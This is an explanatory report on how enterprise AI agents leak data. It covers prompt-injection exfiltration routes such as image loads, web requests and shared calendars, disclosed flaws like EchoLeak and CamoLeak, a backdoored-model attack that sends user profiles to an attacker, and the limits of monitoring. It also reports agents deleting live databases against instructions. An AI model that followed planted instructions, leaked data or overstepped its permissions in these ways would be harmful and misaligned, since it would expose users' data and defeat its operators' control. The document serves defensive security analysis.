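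Even tools that seem unable to send anything can leak data, because the requests they make can contain it. If the support assistant searches the web for "Marta Nowak invoice dispute", whoever runs the search service learns that Marta Nowak is disputing an invoice. An attacker who can influence what the agent requests, and who runs the site that receives the request, can use web search to collect anything the agent can read. This is possible even though the company may list web search as read-only because it can't change anything in the company's systems.

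### Three conditions

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes that an attacker can steal data this way when an agent has access to private data, is exposed to the attacker's content, and can send something out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

The support assistant meets all three conditions in its normal work. It reads customer records, anyone can write to it by filing a ticket, and its replies go to people outside the company. Removing any one condition would stop the attack but make the assistant less useful. Without customer records, for example, it couldn't tell a customer which plan they are on.

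A company also has to look at agents that work together. Suppose one agent reads tickets and customer records but can't contact anyone outside the company, and a second agent sends emails based on the first one's notes. Neither agent meets all three conditions alone, but together they do.

An agent that meets the conditions may still leak nothing, because the model may not follow the planted instructions. But some attackers don't need the second condition. An attacker who has stolen an agent's token doesn't need the agent to read anything, and a model with a backdoor trained into it already contains the attacker's instructions.

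### Ways out

Messages, such as the public ticket comments in Trend Micro's demonstration, are the most obvious way for stolen data to leave. The search example shows why web requests are less obvious.

An agent's answer can also make the reader's own software send the data. When a chat window displays an answer containing a picture stored on another site, the browser automatically requests the picture, and that request can carry the data to the site's owner. The agent's history of tool calls doesn't record the transfer because the agent only wrote an answer.

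Attackers can also steal data through shared workspaces such as calendars and documents, and the data may never leave the cloud service the company already uses. Hackread's *Google Gemini AI Tricked Into Leaking Calendar Data via Meeting Invites* describes a demonstration by the security company Miggo. Planted instructions made Google's Gemini assistant create a new meeting and copy private information into it, which anyone with access to the meeting could have read. Gemini's only reply to the user was that the time slot was free.

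Companies often let agents use certain outside services without asking permission each time, which is risky when those services also host material from strangers. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code treated all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, as approved. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in the main public catalogue of software flaws, an attacker who could get text in front of the agent could use pages they controlled on the site to receive files and other data. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163. The entry recorded no exploitation as of 23 June 2026. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw as medium severity in its *CVE-2026-54316* (2026).

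### Four disclosures

Researchers have shown that these exits work in widely used products. The table gives the dates on which they published.

| Disclosure | What the attacker needed | What the victim had to do | Data at risk | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (June 2025) | To send one email, from any address | Use Copilot normally | Anything Copilot had loaded, including emails, files and chats | Microsoft patched the service |
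| CamoLeak, GitHub Copilot Chat (October 2025) | To write a pull request that the victim would look at | Ask Copilot Chat about it | Private code, keys and issues | GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from displaying images |
| GeminiJack, Gemini Enterprise (December 2025) | To share a document or send an email or invitation | Run a routine search | Emails, calendars and documents | Google changed how the product retrieves data |
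| Comment and Control, three coding agents (April 2026) | To post text in a GitHub repository | Nothing for two agents; assign an issue to the third | Credentials within the agent's reach | Partial changes by Anthropic and Google |

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and Teams chats. In the EchoLeak attack, the attacker's email could work without the employee opening it. If the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email seemed to cover, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Text planted in the email could then make Copilot include sensitive details in its answer, in a form that the browser sent to the attacker.

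Aim Security, which found the flaw, called it "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link, though they still had to ask Copilot something. Aim's report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), argues that no setting available to a company's administrators could have prevented the attack. Microsoft already had a filter for planted instructions, removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers and restricted where the page could load images from. The attack got past all of these, partly because the data left through one of Microsoft's own services, which the page trusted.

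Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for text from an untrusted source that makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is a form of the confused deputy problem. He calls EchoLeak the first practical attack of its kind on an AI application, but Willison described it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The new part seems to be that it needed no click in a product that so many companies use. Aim sold protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to emphasise the novelty.

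Aim told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers didn't have to install anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw. Microsoft runs the service, so it has the records to check this, but outsiders can't repeat the check.

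Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how text hidden in a stranger's pull request could take control of GitHub Copilot Chat's answers when a developer asked for help with it. This put the developer's private code at risk because Copilot Chat acts with the permissions of whoever is asking. An attacker would therefore gain most if a senior developer asked about the change. In the demonstration, the researcher obtained a description of an unpatched security flaw from a private project. He also had Copilot search the victim's code for Amazon cloud keys and leak the result.

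The researcher found the flaw in June 2025, and GitHub had fixed it by 14 August. The fix turned off images, which blocked the route he had used to take data out. That change alone wouldn't stop hidden text from making Copilot recommend a malicious software package, which he also demonstrated. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classifies one news article about CamoLeak as showing realised harm, but Legit Security describes only its own tests.

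Noma Security, which later disclosed GrafanaGhost, found the GeminiJack flaw in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day. It affected Gemini Enterprise, which employees use to search their company's Gmail, calendars and documents. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* explains that the attack started only when an employee ran a routine search, so an attacker would have had to wait for a suitable one. Noma nevertheless called this flaw "zero-click" too, and SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reported that it required no user interaction.

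Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and its related search product, Vertex AI Search, retrieve material, and separated the two products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Google had resolved the problem by November, before Noma published. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) cites coverage that reported no actual harm.

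Comment and Control targeted the credentials that coding agents use. Security engineer Aonan Guan and Johns Hopkins University's Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong tested Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that text in pull request titles, issues or comments could make all three expose secrets. The Anthropic and Google agents started automatically, but someone had to assign the attacker's issue to Copilot.

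The agents leaked the credentials through GitHub itself. Claude Code Security Review, for example, could publish them as if they were a security finding. The researchers didn't need a server of their own to receive the data, so blocking unknown websites would not have helped. Stolen credentials can also lead to worse harm than data loss, as in the Cline incident.

Anthropic rated the problem critical, paid the researchers $100 and blocked one of the tools they had used. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to its agent's instructions. GitHub paid $500 and called the problem a known architectural limitation. Guan told SecurityWeek that neither Anthropic's nor Google's change addressed the underlying risk, because the agents kept broad powers while reading text from strangers. He had not tried to get fully past Anthropic's fix, but his objection is convincing. A security review agent needs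 to read code and report on it, and Anthropic could have given it only the tools to do that.

Researchers presented similar findings at the Black Hat security conference in August, after testing Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex in the vendors' own GitHub repositories, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. In Anthropic's case, an instruction planted in an issue let them run commands, read files and take credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's API. Anthropic released several patches. eSecurity Planet connects these with the Hugging Face flaw, but that flaw's official entry describes only how data leaves, not the rest of the attack.

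### Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, attackers stole data from companies that used Drift, an AI chat agent made by the software company Salesloft. The attackers did not have to deceive the agent. Drift talks to potential customers and passes their details to sales staff. Companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift held an access token for each connection.

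The attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client note from the law firm McDermott. Google's advisory on the breach, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that a group Google calls UNC6395 then used the tokens from at least 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce customers. The data included support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities. Some affected companies believe the attackers wanted contact details and support information for later attacks.

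The attackers didn't need Drift's language model, so none of the safeguards that EchoLeak had to get past would have stopped them. Hidden text in an email or a pull request usually exposes only what one person can see, but a breach at a supplier that stores tokens for all its customers can expose hundreds of companies at once. According to a Google analyst cited in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*, one token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

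The best public figure for the number of victims is an upper estimate. Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", but Google did not confirm that each one lost data. Salesforce said that the campaign had affected only a "small number of customers", as CPO Magazine reported, but gave no total. The two statements may both be accurate, because 700 would still be a small share of Salesforce's customers.

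Salesforce also at first assumed that the breach affected only companies that had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, two days after publishing its advisory, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection. It told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft and Salesforce deactivated the stolen Salesforce tokens and removed Drift from Salesforce's app marketplace.

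### How often does a model send the data?

The disclosures show that an attack can work, but not how often models follow the attacker's instructions. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) measured this for 28 models. The researchers gave an agent a tool for reading web pages and a fictional company's knowledge base, which contained a secret about an invented "Project Alpha". A user asked the agent to summarise an article on a page they controlled. Hidden text on the page told the agent to look up the secret and send it to their server using the same web tool. An attack counted as successful only if the secret reached the server.

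Each model faced 1,068 attempts, made up of 89 planted texts in 12 versions each. The results varied enormously.

| Model | Share of attempts in which it sent the secret |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Mercury | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 nano and four others | 0.0% |

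More than half of the models sent the secret in fewer than 2% of attempts. Rall and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and resistance across all the models, although the 70-billion-parameter version of Hermes 4 sent the secret 6.0% of the time and the 405-billion version only 0.1%. They credit OpenAI's good results to training that teaches its models to rank a developer's or user's instructions above text from a tool. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

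Some of the planted texts that worked best had been public since 2023. Rewriting or disguising a text generally made it less effective, because it became harder for the model to follow. The researchers tried each version only once, so an attacker who kept trying might do better. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice, a model that resists a text once will often resist it again, so the real chance is probably lower.

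The experiment assumes that a single agent has both the company's data and web access, and that nothing outside the model checks what it sends. It also takes the agent straight to the attacker's page, whereas a real attacker would first have to get that page into the agent's search results. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence of how much models can differ than of how a current one would perform.

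### When the model itself is malicious

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built and tested Back-Reveal, an attack that doesn't depend on what the agent reads. The attacker takes a free, open model, trains it further and publishes it as a specialist assistant for some profession. It works as advertised until a user's question contains a particular combination of ordinary terms from that field. The model then looks up the information it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker in a request that resembles a normal search. It also answers the question, so the user has no obvious reason to suspect anything.

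Zhang and Pei trained three models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, to serve video streaming users, people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. For each combination of model, user group and trigger length, they asked 1,000 questions containing the trigger. The backdoor activated in 94.3% to 98.8% of cases, meaning that the model tried to read the stored user data and then to contact the attacker's server. The researchers used invented personal data and ran the tool calls in an isolated test environment.

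The backdoor would be hard to find with ordinary quality tests. The altered models scored only 0.9% lower than the originals on MT-Bench, a standard test of how well a model converses. When general questions didn't contain the trigger, a backdoor with a one-word trigger still activated about 1% of the time, and one with a longer trigger 0.3% of the time or less. A company might still catch the backdoor by recording tool calls during testing, because at a rate of 0.2%, 1,000 ordinary questions would set it off about twice.

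The attacker's server can reply with text that leads the model to ask the user for more details, so the attacker could learn more over a longer conversation. Zhang and Pei estimate that after five exchanges the attacker would have about 7.8 of the 10 items in a user's profile. They calculated this from success rates for the separate steps, assuming that the user always cooperates, and did not observe it in real conversations. Their formula and success rates give roughly 5 to 6.5 items, so 7.8 looks too high even for a cooperative user.

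Two commercial-style filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, did little to stop the server's replies. Both checked the text coming back to the model for planted instructions, but neither examined what the model sent out. The test was fair for the filters as the researchers configured them, but it doesn't show how well the attack would work against a company that inspects or restricts outgoing traffic.

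The activation rate of more than 94% applies only after a company has installed the attacker's model, so it can't be compared with Grok 4's 72.4%. That figure measures how often an outsider could manipulate a model not designed to leak data. *Back-Reveal* also requires an agent that stores private information about its users and can send requests to any server. Zhang and Pei note that their attack is aimed at companies that download and run open models themselves, and that hosted services with strict lists of permitted connections are less exposed.

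*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) treats *Back-Reveal* as evidence that such an attack is feasible, not that it is common. Matsuoka also points out that a model running on a company's own machines, cut off from outside networks, cannot send data to its maker by itself, even if someone has trained it to try.

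## How much of this has happened outside the laboratory?

Attackers have stolen large amounts of data and money in incidents involving companies' AI tools. There are few public cases of them doing so by manipulating an agent, and most of the evidence for that kind of attack comes from tests and demonstrations.

### A scale of evidence

People use the word "incident" for both a theft and a researcher's demonstration. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) counts harm as realised only if a real person or organisation suffered it. It therefore lists EchoLeak as a demonstrated flaw, although the title of an academic paper about EchoLeak calls it a "real-world" exploit. The table sorts the evidence into finer categories, from weakest to strongest.

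| Level of evidence | What it establishes | Cases from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical scenario | Somebody competent thinks it could happen | The Australian Signals Directorate's procurement and ticket-handling agents |
| Test on a simulated system | Models can fail this way under set conditions | CyberDual, SEVRA-BENCH, Back-Reveal |
| Flaw shown in a real product | An attacker could have done it to customers | EchoLeak, CamoLeak, GeminiJack, Comment and Control, RoguePilot |
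| Exploitation by an attacker | Somebody did it without permission | Cline |
| Confirmed loss | A victim lost data or money | Salesloft Drift, Binance |

The levels measure how well established the harm is, not how much the AI contributed to it. The Salesloft Drift attackers did not have to manipulate a model, and Binance's AI tool reportedly helped with one stage of the break-in. Of the cases in the table where somebody appears to have manipulated a company's agent, Cline is the strongest, and its users got an unwanted program rather than a measurable loss.

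The evidence also differs between the four harms. Data theft and false approvals have both led to confirmed losses, through stolen credentials. The best evidence for tampered code is Cline's unauthorised release. The best evidence for falsified reports comes from the tests in which planted documents misled commercial data agents, and no attacker is publicly known to have done this to a company.

### The Promptware survey

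In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that planted instructions have developed into a new kind of malware, which they call promptware. A kill chain is the series of steps an intruder goes through, and theirs has seven: getting text into the model's input, overcoming its refusals, exploring what it can reach, persisting into later sessions, receiving new orders, spreading to other systems and doing the harm.

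They compared this list with 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The abstract reports at least 21 attacks with four or more steps, the introduction at least 15, and the paper's table adds up to 22. The discrepancy may come partly from confusion with the counts for 2025 and January 2026 alone, when there were 21 cases of any length, 15 of them with four or more steps.

Brodt and colleagues describe the 36 cases as "prominent" and give no other selection criteria. Eight involve enterprise tools such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack AI, and another seven involve coding assistants. Nearly all are demonstrations. The exception is Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024 a player got it to transfer $47,000, but Freysa was a public game in which people paid for a chance to win the money.

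The attacks became more elaborate over time. None of the three from 2023 had four or more steps, compared with 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 after that. This is good evidence of what skilled researchers can now do with real products, but weaker evidence about criminals, who have no reason to use more steps than they need.

### Larger counts

The registry built by Kumar and colleagues is much bigger. It has 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026.

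| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported to a vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

These totals include autonomous machines and cases in which a person acted on an AI system's output. In 336 records, a generative AI agent itself took the action. Of those, 81 involved realised harm, and 44 of the 81 were attacks seen in the wild. The 44 may include attacks that didn't involve a compromised agent, because the registry also covers people who misuse their own agents. The count may also miss some relevant attacks. In one case that closely matches Cline, someone used an exposed token to publish an unauthorised package, but the registry files it under flaws reported to vendors.

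A later count separates attacks from accidents more clearly. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to collect 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and check them against the most detailed source available. They corrected 76, usually because of a wrong number, date or model name. Two more conflicted with their sources, including one whose headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

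The researchers kept 199 incidents in which an action chosen by the agent caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Of these, 89 were researchers' demonstrations, 28 came from vendors' evaluations and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports. The remaining 72 caused harm in the wild, but 62 of them had no attacker. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to change nothing. Only 2 of the 72 were prompt injections, compared with 76 of the 89 demonstrations.

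Those labels are judgments based on short summaries. When another AI model labelled the 72 again without seeing the first answers, it agreed in 66 cases about whether there had been an attacker. The count would also leave out a theft like Salesloft Drift, in which the attackers used the tokens directly, without an agent making any decisions. Still, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on how to report agent incidents, also contrasts an extensive academic literature with "relatively few documented operational incidents".

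Breach-investigation reports add little about compromised agents. The headline findings in Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) cover employees using AI without approval and attackers using it to work faster, but include no figure for hijacked agents. Government agencies have published guidance on agents, but there seems to be no official count of hijackings either.

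In IBM's 2026 study of data breach costs, roughly one in five organisations reported an attack on their AI models or applications, and IBM puts the average loss from prompt injection incidents at $5.89 million. If these figures are right, companies have suffered more of these attacks than have been made public. But IBM does not name the victims, so nobody else can check what happened or whether an agent was involved.

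### Planted instructions on the live web

Researchers also look for attacks by searching for the planted text itself. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for thousands of known phrases. After checking the matches, they found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

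Most of these instructions served purposes other than attacking companies. Site owners had placed about 80% of them, often to stop AI systems from copying their content or to reveal automated visitors. Others told the model to produce nonsense or recommend a product. Adding results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions, of which only 13 tried to extract information. Nine of those asked for the AI system's own instructions and four for other secrets. These attempts mainly targeted customer-support agents, which matters for a company with an assistant like the one in the running example.

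The researchers also tested whether 13 models would follow such instructions while summarising a page. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed them most often, at a rate of 8%. When the page kept its original structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Google searched the same archive and published similar results in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a small number of attempts at data theft, which were much less sophisticated than the attacks in published research. Malicious examples increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google did not say how many there were.

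Both searches relied on known phrases, so they could have missed attacks worded differently. Common Crawl also excludes most social media, and neither search could cover private emails, support tickets or shared documents. An attacker targeting a particular company would probably use one of these private channels instead of a public page.

### Why the counts mislead

Researchers look for new flaws and publish when they find them. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 registry records in which a generative agent acted. Without that site, the share of records with realised harm rises from 24% to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%. The share rises because the excluded sources mostly publish demonstrations.

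The same problem can make one kind of agent look safer than another. In the registry, 54% of records about fully autonomous agents involve realised harm, compared with 8% for simple assistants, but most of the assistant records are demonstrations. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full registry so that each group had the same mix of attacks, accidents and demonstrations, the shares ranged only from 34% to 45%.

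Vendors have a reason to make the problem sound common. NeuralTrust, which sells protection for agents, reports in *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) that one in five organisations has had a breach related to an AI agent. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells such products too. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes a new permission system, repeats a survey figure of 88%, but that covers "confirmed or suspected" incidents. In March 2026, Recorded Future's *Emerging Enterprise Security Risks of AI* (2026) was still predicting how the first agentic data breach would happen, so these sources can't all be describing the same kind of event.

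Headlines can exaggerate a finding further. Google searched web pages and found the planted text but no successful hijacking. AI News (2026) reported this as a warning that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' agents. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting software flaws. CGTN's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, report says* (2026) called these breaches "AI-related".

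Other errors make the counts too low. A company may not notice a small change to its code or sales figures, and even AI developers have missed what their own agents did. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. One of these incidents had gone undetected for months. O'Flaherty's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic may be investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their agents breached security. Most of the incidents publicly described so far did not involve an attacker, but a company that can't detect an agent misbehaving will also struggle to detect that somebody has hijacked it.

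Victims may also keep quiet, or report the incident as something other than an AI incident. The security company Zscaler disclosed that it had lost data through Salesloft Drift. Security Point Break (2026) accurately discusses that loss as an example of a breach through a supplier, but anyone searching for AI incidents could miss it. The registry also gives a whole campaign one record, so a theft from hundreds of companies counts the same as one user's deleted files.

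To estimate risk from these counts, a company would need to know how many agents are in use, what they are allowed to do and how often attackers try to manipulate them, but this information isn't available. The registry's 44 harmful attacks would be about one for every 2,300 agents if businesses had 100,000 agents, or one for every 227,000 if they had 10 million. None of the registry's 487 records has usable information about the agents' access to tools, so the registry can't be used to tell whether agents with more permissions cause more harm. It also rarely includes successful defences.

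### New threat or familiar failure?

Some security specialists see compromised agents as a new kind of insider threat. An agent has a legitimate account and access to the company's data, but an outsider can redirect it with a message. Microsoft has warned that agents could become "double agents", as Hwang reports in *Microsoft report warns of double-agent risks as AI agents spread*. Brodt and colleagues argue that filtering for planted text is not enough, because the later steps of an attack depend on what is in the agent's memory and what it can access.

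Others see familiar failures of credentials and permissions, with an AI component. IBM found that 92% of the organisations reporting attacks on their AI lacked proper access controls for it, though this would mean little if organisations without such attacks lacked the controls just as often. Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026) also supports part of this view. It describes AI as a target for attackers but treats the control of identities, including those of agents, as the main defence.

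The Salesloft Drift case fits the second view almost completely, because the stolen tokens would have worked the same way if Drift had contained no language model. The Binance case mostly fits it too, because the attackers relied on stolen credentials, but a fuller account of the internal AI tool could change that assessment.

The Cline attack gives the first view more support. A stranger most likely got into the release process by writing instructions to an agent, and an ordinary issue-sorting program would not have followed them. But the attack also depended on the shared cache. Without it, the publishing tokens would have been safe even if an attacker had hijacked the agent.

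There is no clear public case of a loss through an agent that had only the permissions its job required. A confirmed case would be the strongest evidence for a new threat. The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft Copilot showed that such a loss could happen, because Copilot has to read an employee's emails to answer questions about them, but Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues also suggest that the more familiar routes deserve attention. They rebuilt 108 situations from reported incidents and tested five recent models in them. Depending on the model, planted text led to harm in 0% to 28% of runs, while malicious or altered tools and software packages led to harm in 49% to 73%. Companies had trouble with malicious packages long before they had agents, and attackers have already adapted such packages to target agents. *aiAuthZ* cites postmark-mcp, an email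 tool for agents that had 15 clean releases before one included code to steal emails.

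## Why do these actions look like legitimate work?

A hijacked agent often has no need to break into anything. It uses an account the company gave it to do things the company allows, so software that looks for break-ins may find nothing unusual. Suppose the support assistant's log contains this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday, 14:06 |
| Account | support-assistant |
| Login | Valid access token |
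| Action | Sent reply to ticket 48213 |
| Attachment | List of accounts, 40 rows |
| Result | Success |

If a reseller that manages 40 accounts asked for a list of them, the assistant did its job. The log entry would look the same if a stranger had planted instructions in the ticket and the assistant had sent out the details of 40 other customers.

### What the entry leaves out

A valid login is very little evidence that an action is legitimate, because the mail system checks only the agent's token, and the token keeps working when a stranger's text starts to steer the model. Goel notes that an attacker can use an agent's inherited authority this way without exploiting any software vulnerability, so a tool that looks for exploits won't detect the attack.

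The company also allows every step, because the assistant has to read customer records, create files and reply to tickets. A rule against any of these would have blocked the reseller's request too.

Any harm comes from the order of the steps or the reason for them. Reading 40 records is harmless unless the assistant then sends them to the wrong person. Shen and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads a malicious file in a public GitHub repository and then uses a second tool to take data from private repositories. Both tools work as their makers intended. Shen and colleagues also warn that an agent can work out a private fact from sources that are harmless on their own. For example, an employee's calendar and a list of clinic addresses might together reveal an illness.

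The log entry also omits who asked for the reply and what the assistant had read beforehand. If the assistant serves forty people through one account, all their requests appear under the same name. Goel recommends tokens that carry the user's own authority, partly because they keep each request linked to the user who made it. But even a log that names the user may leave out the text that changed the model's behavior. Shen and colleagues say that most monitoring systems can't inspect the tool descriptions that guide a model's choices. They add that network software for preventing data loss often misses what agents do, because it doesn't inspect the messages between agents and their tools.

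Finally, an honest agent's behaviour varies so much that an odd action is weak evidence of an attack. Goel's agent, for example, would often have set off an alarm for unnecessary use of its command tool even with no attacker present.

Companies report similar behaviour. A survey by the research firm EMA found that 65% of enterprises had seen AI agents act out of scope (Mascellino, 2026). Another, by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the second survey, and both surveys count only what respondents had noticed. Neither percentage shows how often an individual agent exceeds its limits. Still, if agents exceed their limits at more than half of companies, a security team can't assume that every such case is a hijacking.

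### Comparison with a human insider

Companies already have a version of this problem with employees. A clerk who copies the customer list before joining a competitor also has a valid login and permission to read the records. Security teams look for changes in the clerk's habits, such as logging in at 3 a.m. or opening files that nobody in that job normally needs. They may also know that he resigned last week, which suggests a motive.

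Most of these clues are missing with an agent. The support assistant works at 3 a.m. because customers write then. It has no career or grudges, and its habits may change overnight when the supplier updates the model. A hijacking can also last for only one ticket. The assistant might handle 5,000 tickets properly, leak data on the next one and then go back to normal, so its past conduct is a poor guide to what it is doing now.

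*The Helpful Agent Problem*, published by the data security company Cyera, argues that agents can behave as insiders and cause harm that "looks, from a technical standpoint, entirely intentional and correct". The harm does look that way in an access log, but an agent is in some ways easier to investigate than a human employee. The company can keep everything the agent read and wrote. Most of the agent's tasks start with a written request, which an investigator can compare with what it did. Engineers can also give the same request to a copy of the agent that has no access to real systems and see whether it makes the same choice, although a model may answer differently the second time.

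All of this depends on whether the company kept the ticket and the agent's other inputs. Asking the agent to explain itself is less useful, because whoever hijacked it may also influence its answer.

### Ten malicious actions in a million

Suppose a large company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are malicious. The company buys a detector that catches 90% of malicious actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

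The detector catches 9 of the 10 malicious actions. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 legitimate actions, or about 1,000. The security team gets about 1,009 alarms a day, of which 9 (0.9%) are real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the team needs about 84 hours of work a day, or eleven people working full-time.

A detector that correctly clears 99.9% of harmless actions still produces mostly false alarms here because of the low base rate, which is the share of examined actions that are malicious. Only one action in 100,000 is malicious, so for every 100,000 actions the detector would flag about 100 harmless ones and, on average, at most one malicious one. The table shows the results for other false-alarm rates.

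| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | About 10 | 9 | 47% |

Catching more attacks would change the team's workload much less. A detector that caught all 10 malicious actions but still wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would raise about 1,010 alarms, of which 10 would be real.

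The company could do better by judging whole tasks instead of single actions. Suppose the million actions belong to 20,000 tasks of 50 actions each, and all 10 malicious actions fall within two of those tasks. With the same error rates, the detector would raise about 20 false alarms a day and catch an average of 1.8 of the two hijacked tasks. The team would have about 22 alarms to check instead of 1,009, and about 8% would be real.

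That gain comes only from having fewer things to check. A detector that checks a whole task can also use the order of the steps, which may lower its error rates. But one bad step may be hard to spot among 49 harmless ones, much as AI code reviewers missed more planted flaws when they had to read long histories. An alarm at the end of a task may also come after the data has left the company.

### What real alerts look like

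The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) analyses about 16.9 million alerts sent to companies' security operations centres, the teams that watch for intrusions. About 73,000 of the alerts came from the use of AI tools and agents. Of these, 94.1% were legitimate activity. Another 5.8% pointed to a weakness, such as a coding agent running with its permission safeguards switched off. Only 0.02% were confirmed attacks.

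That is roughly 15 attacks, or one in every 5,000 alerts. The alerts that security teams received in this study were far less likely to be real than the alarms in the worked example, where one in 112 was real.

Coding agents cause most of the false alarms. In their ordinary work they run system commands, read stored credentials, open network tunnels and download packages, and an intruder does much the same early in a break-in. The number of AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, though they were still only 0.43% of all alerts. At that rate, a team with 100 of these alerts in February would have had 785 in June, with hardly any more attacks among them.

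Employees can also leak data by pasting documents into chatbots or connecting outside AI services to their work accounts. According to the article, this rarely sets off an alert on the employee's computer, so a team that ranks problems by alert count could spend most of its time on developers' machines and miss the leaks.

The analysts appear to work for a company that investigates alerts for its customers, and they sorted these alerts themselves. Their figures also cover only activity that a detector flagged, so they can't show what share of all attacks the detectors caught.

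### Accidents that look like attacks

Even when an agent has done something harmful, there may be no attacker. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database, as a saboteur might have done, but no attacker was involved.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) describes a similar case from April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus was supposed to be working in a test environment. When it ran into a problem with a credential, it sent a command to the company's live systems without asking anyone, and within nine seconds the entire production database and its backups were deleted. Rental businesses lost access to their reservations and customer records. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old copy, so some data was permanently lost.

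The hosting service carried out the command, as it would have for an attacker with the same access. To tell a hijacking from an accident, an investigator would have to check whether the agent had read a planted instruction before it sent the command, or only an ordinary error message about a credential.

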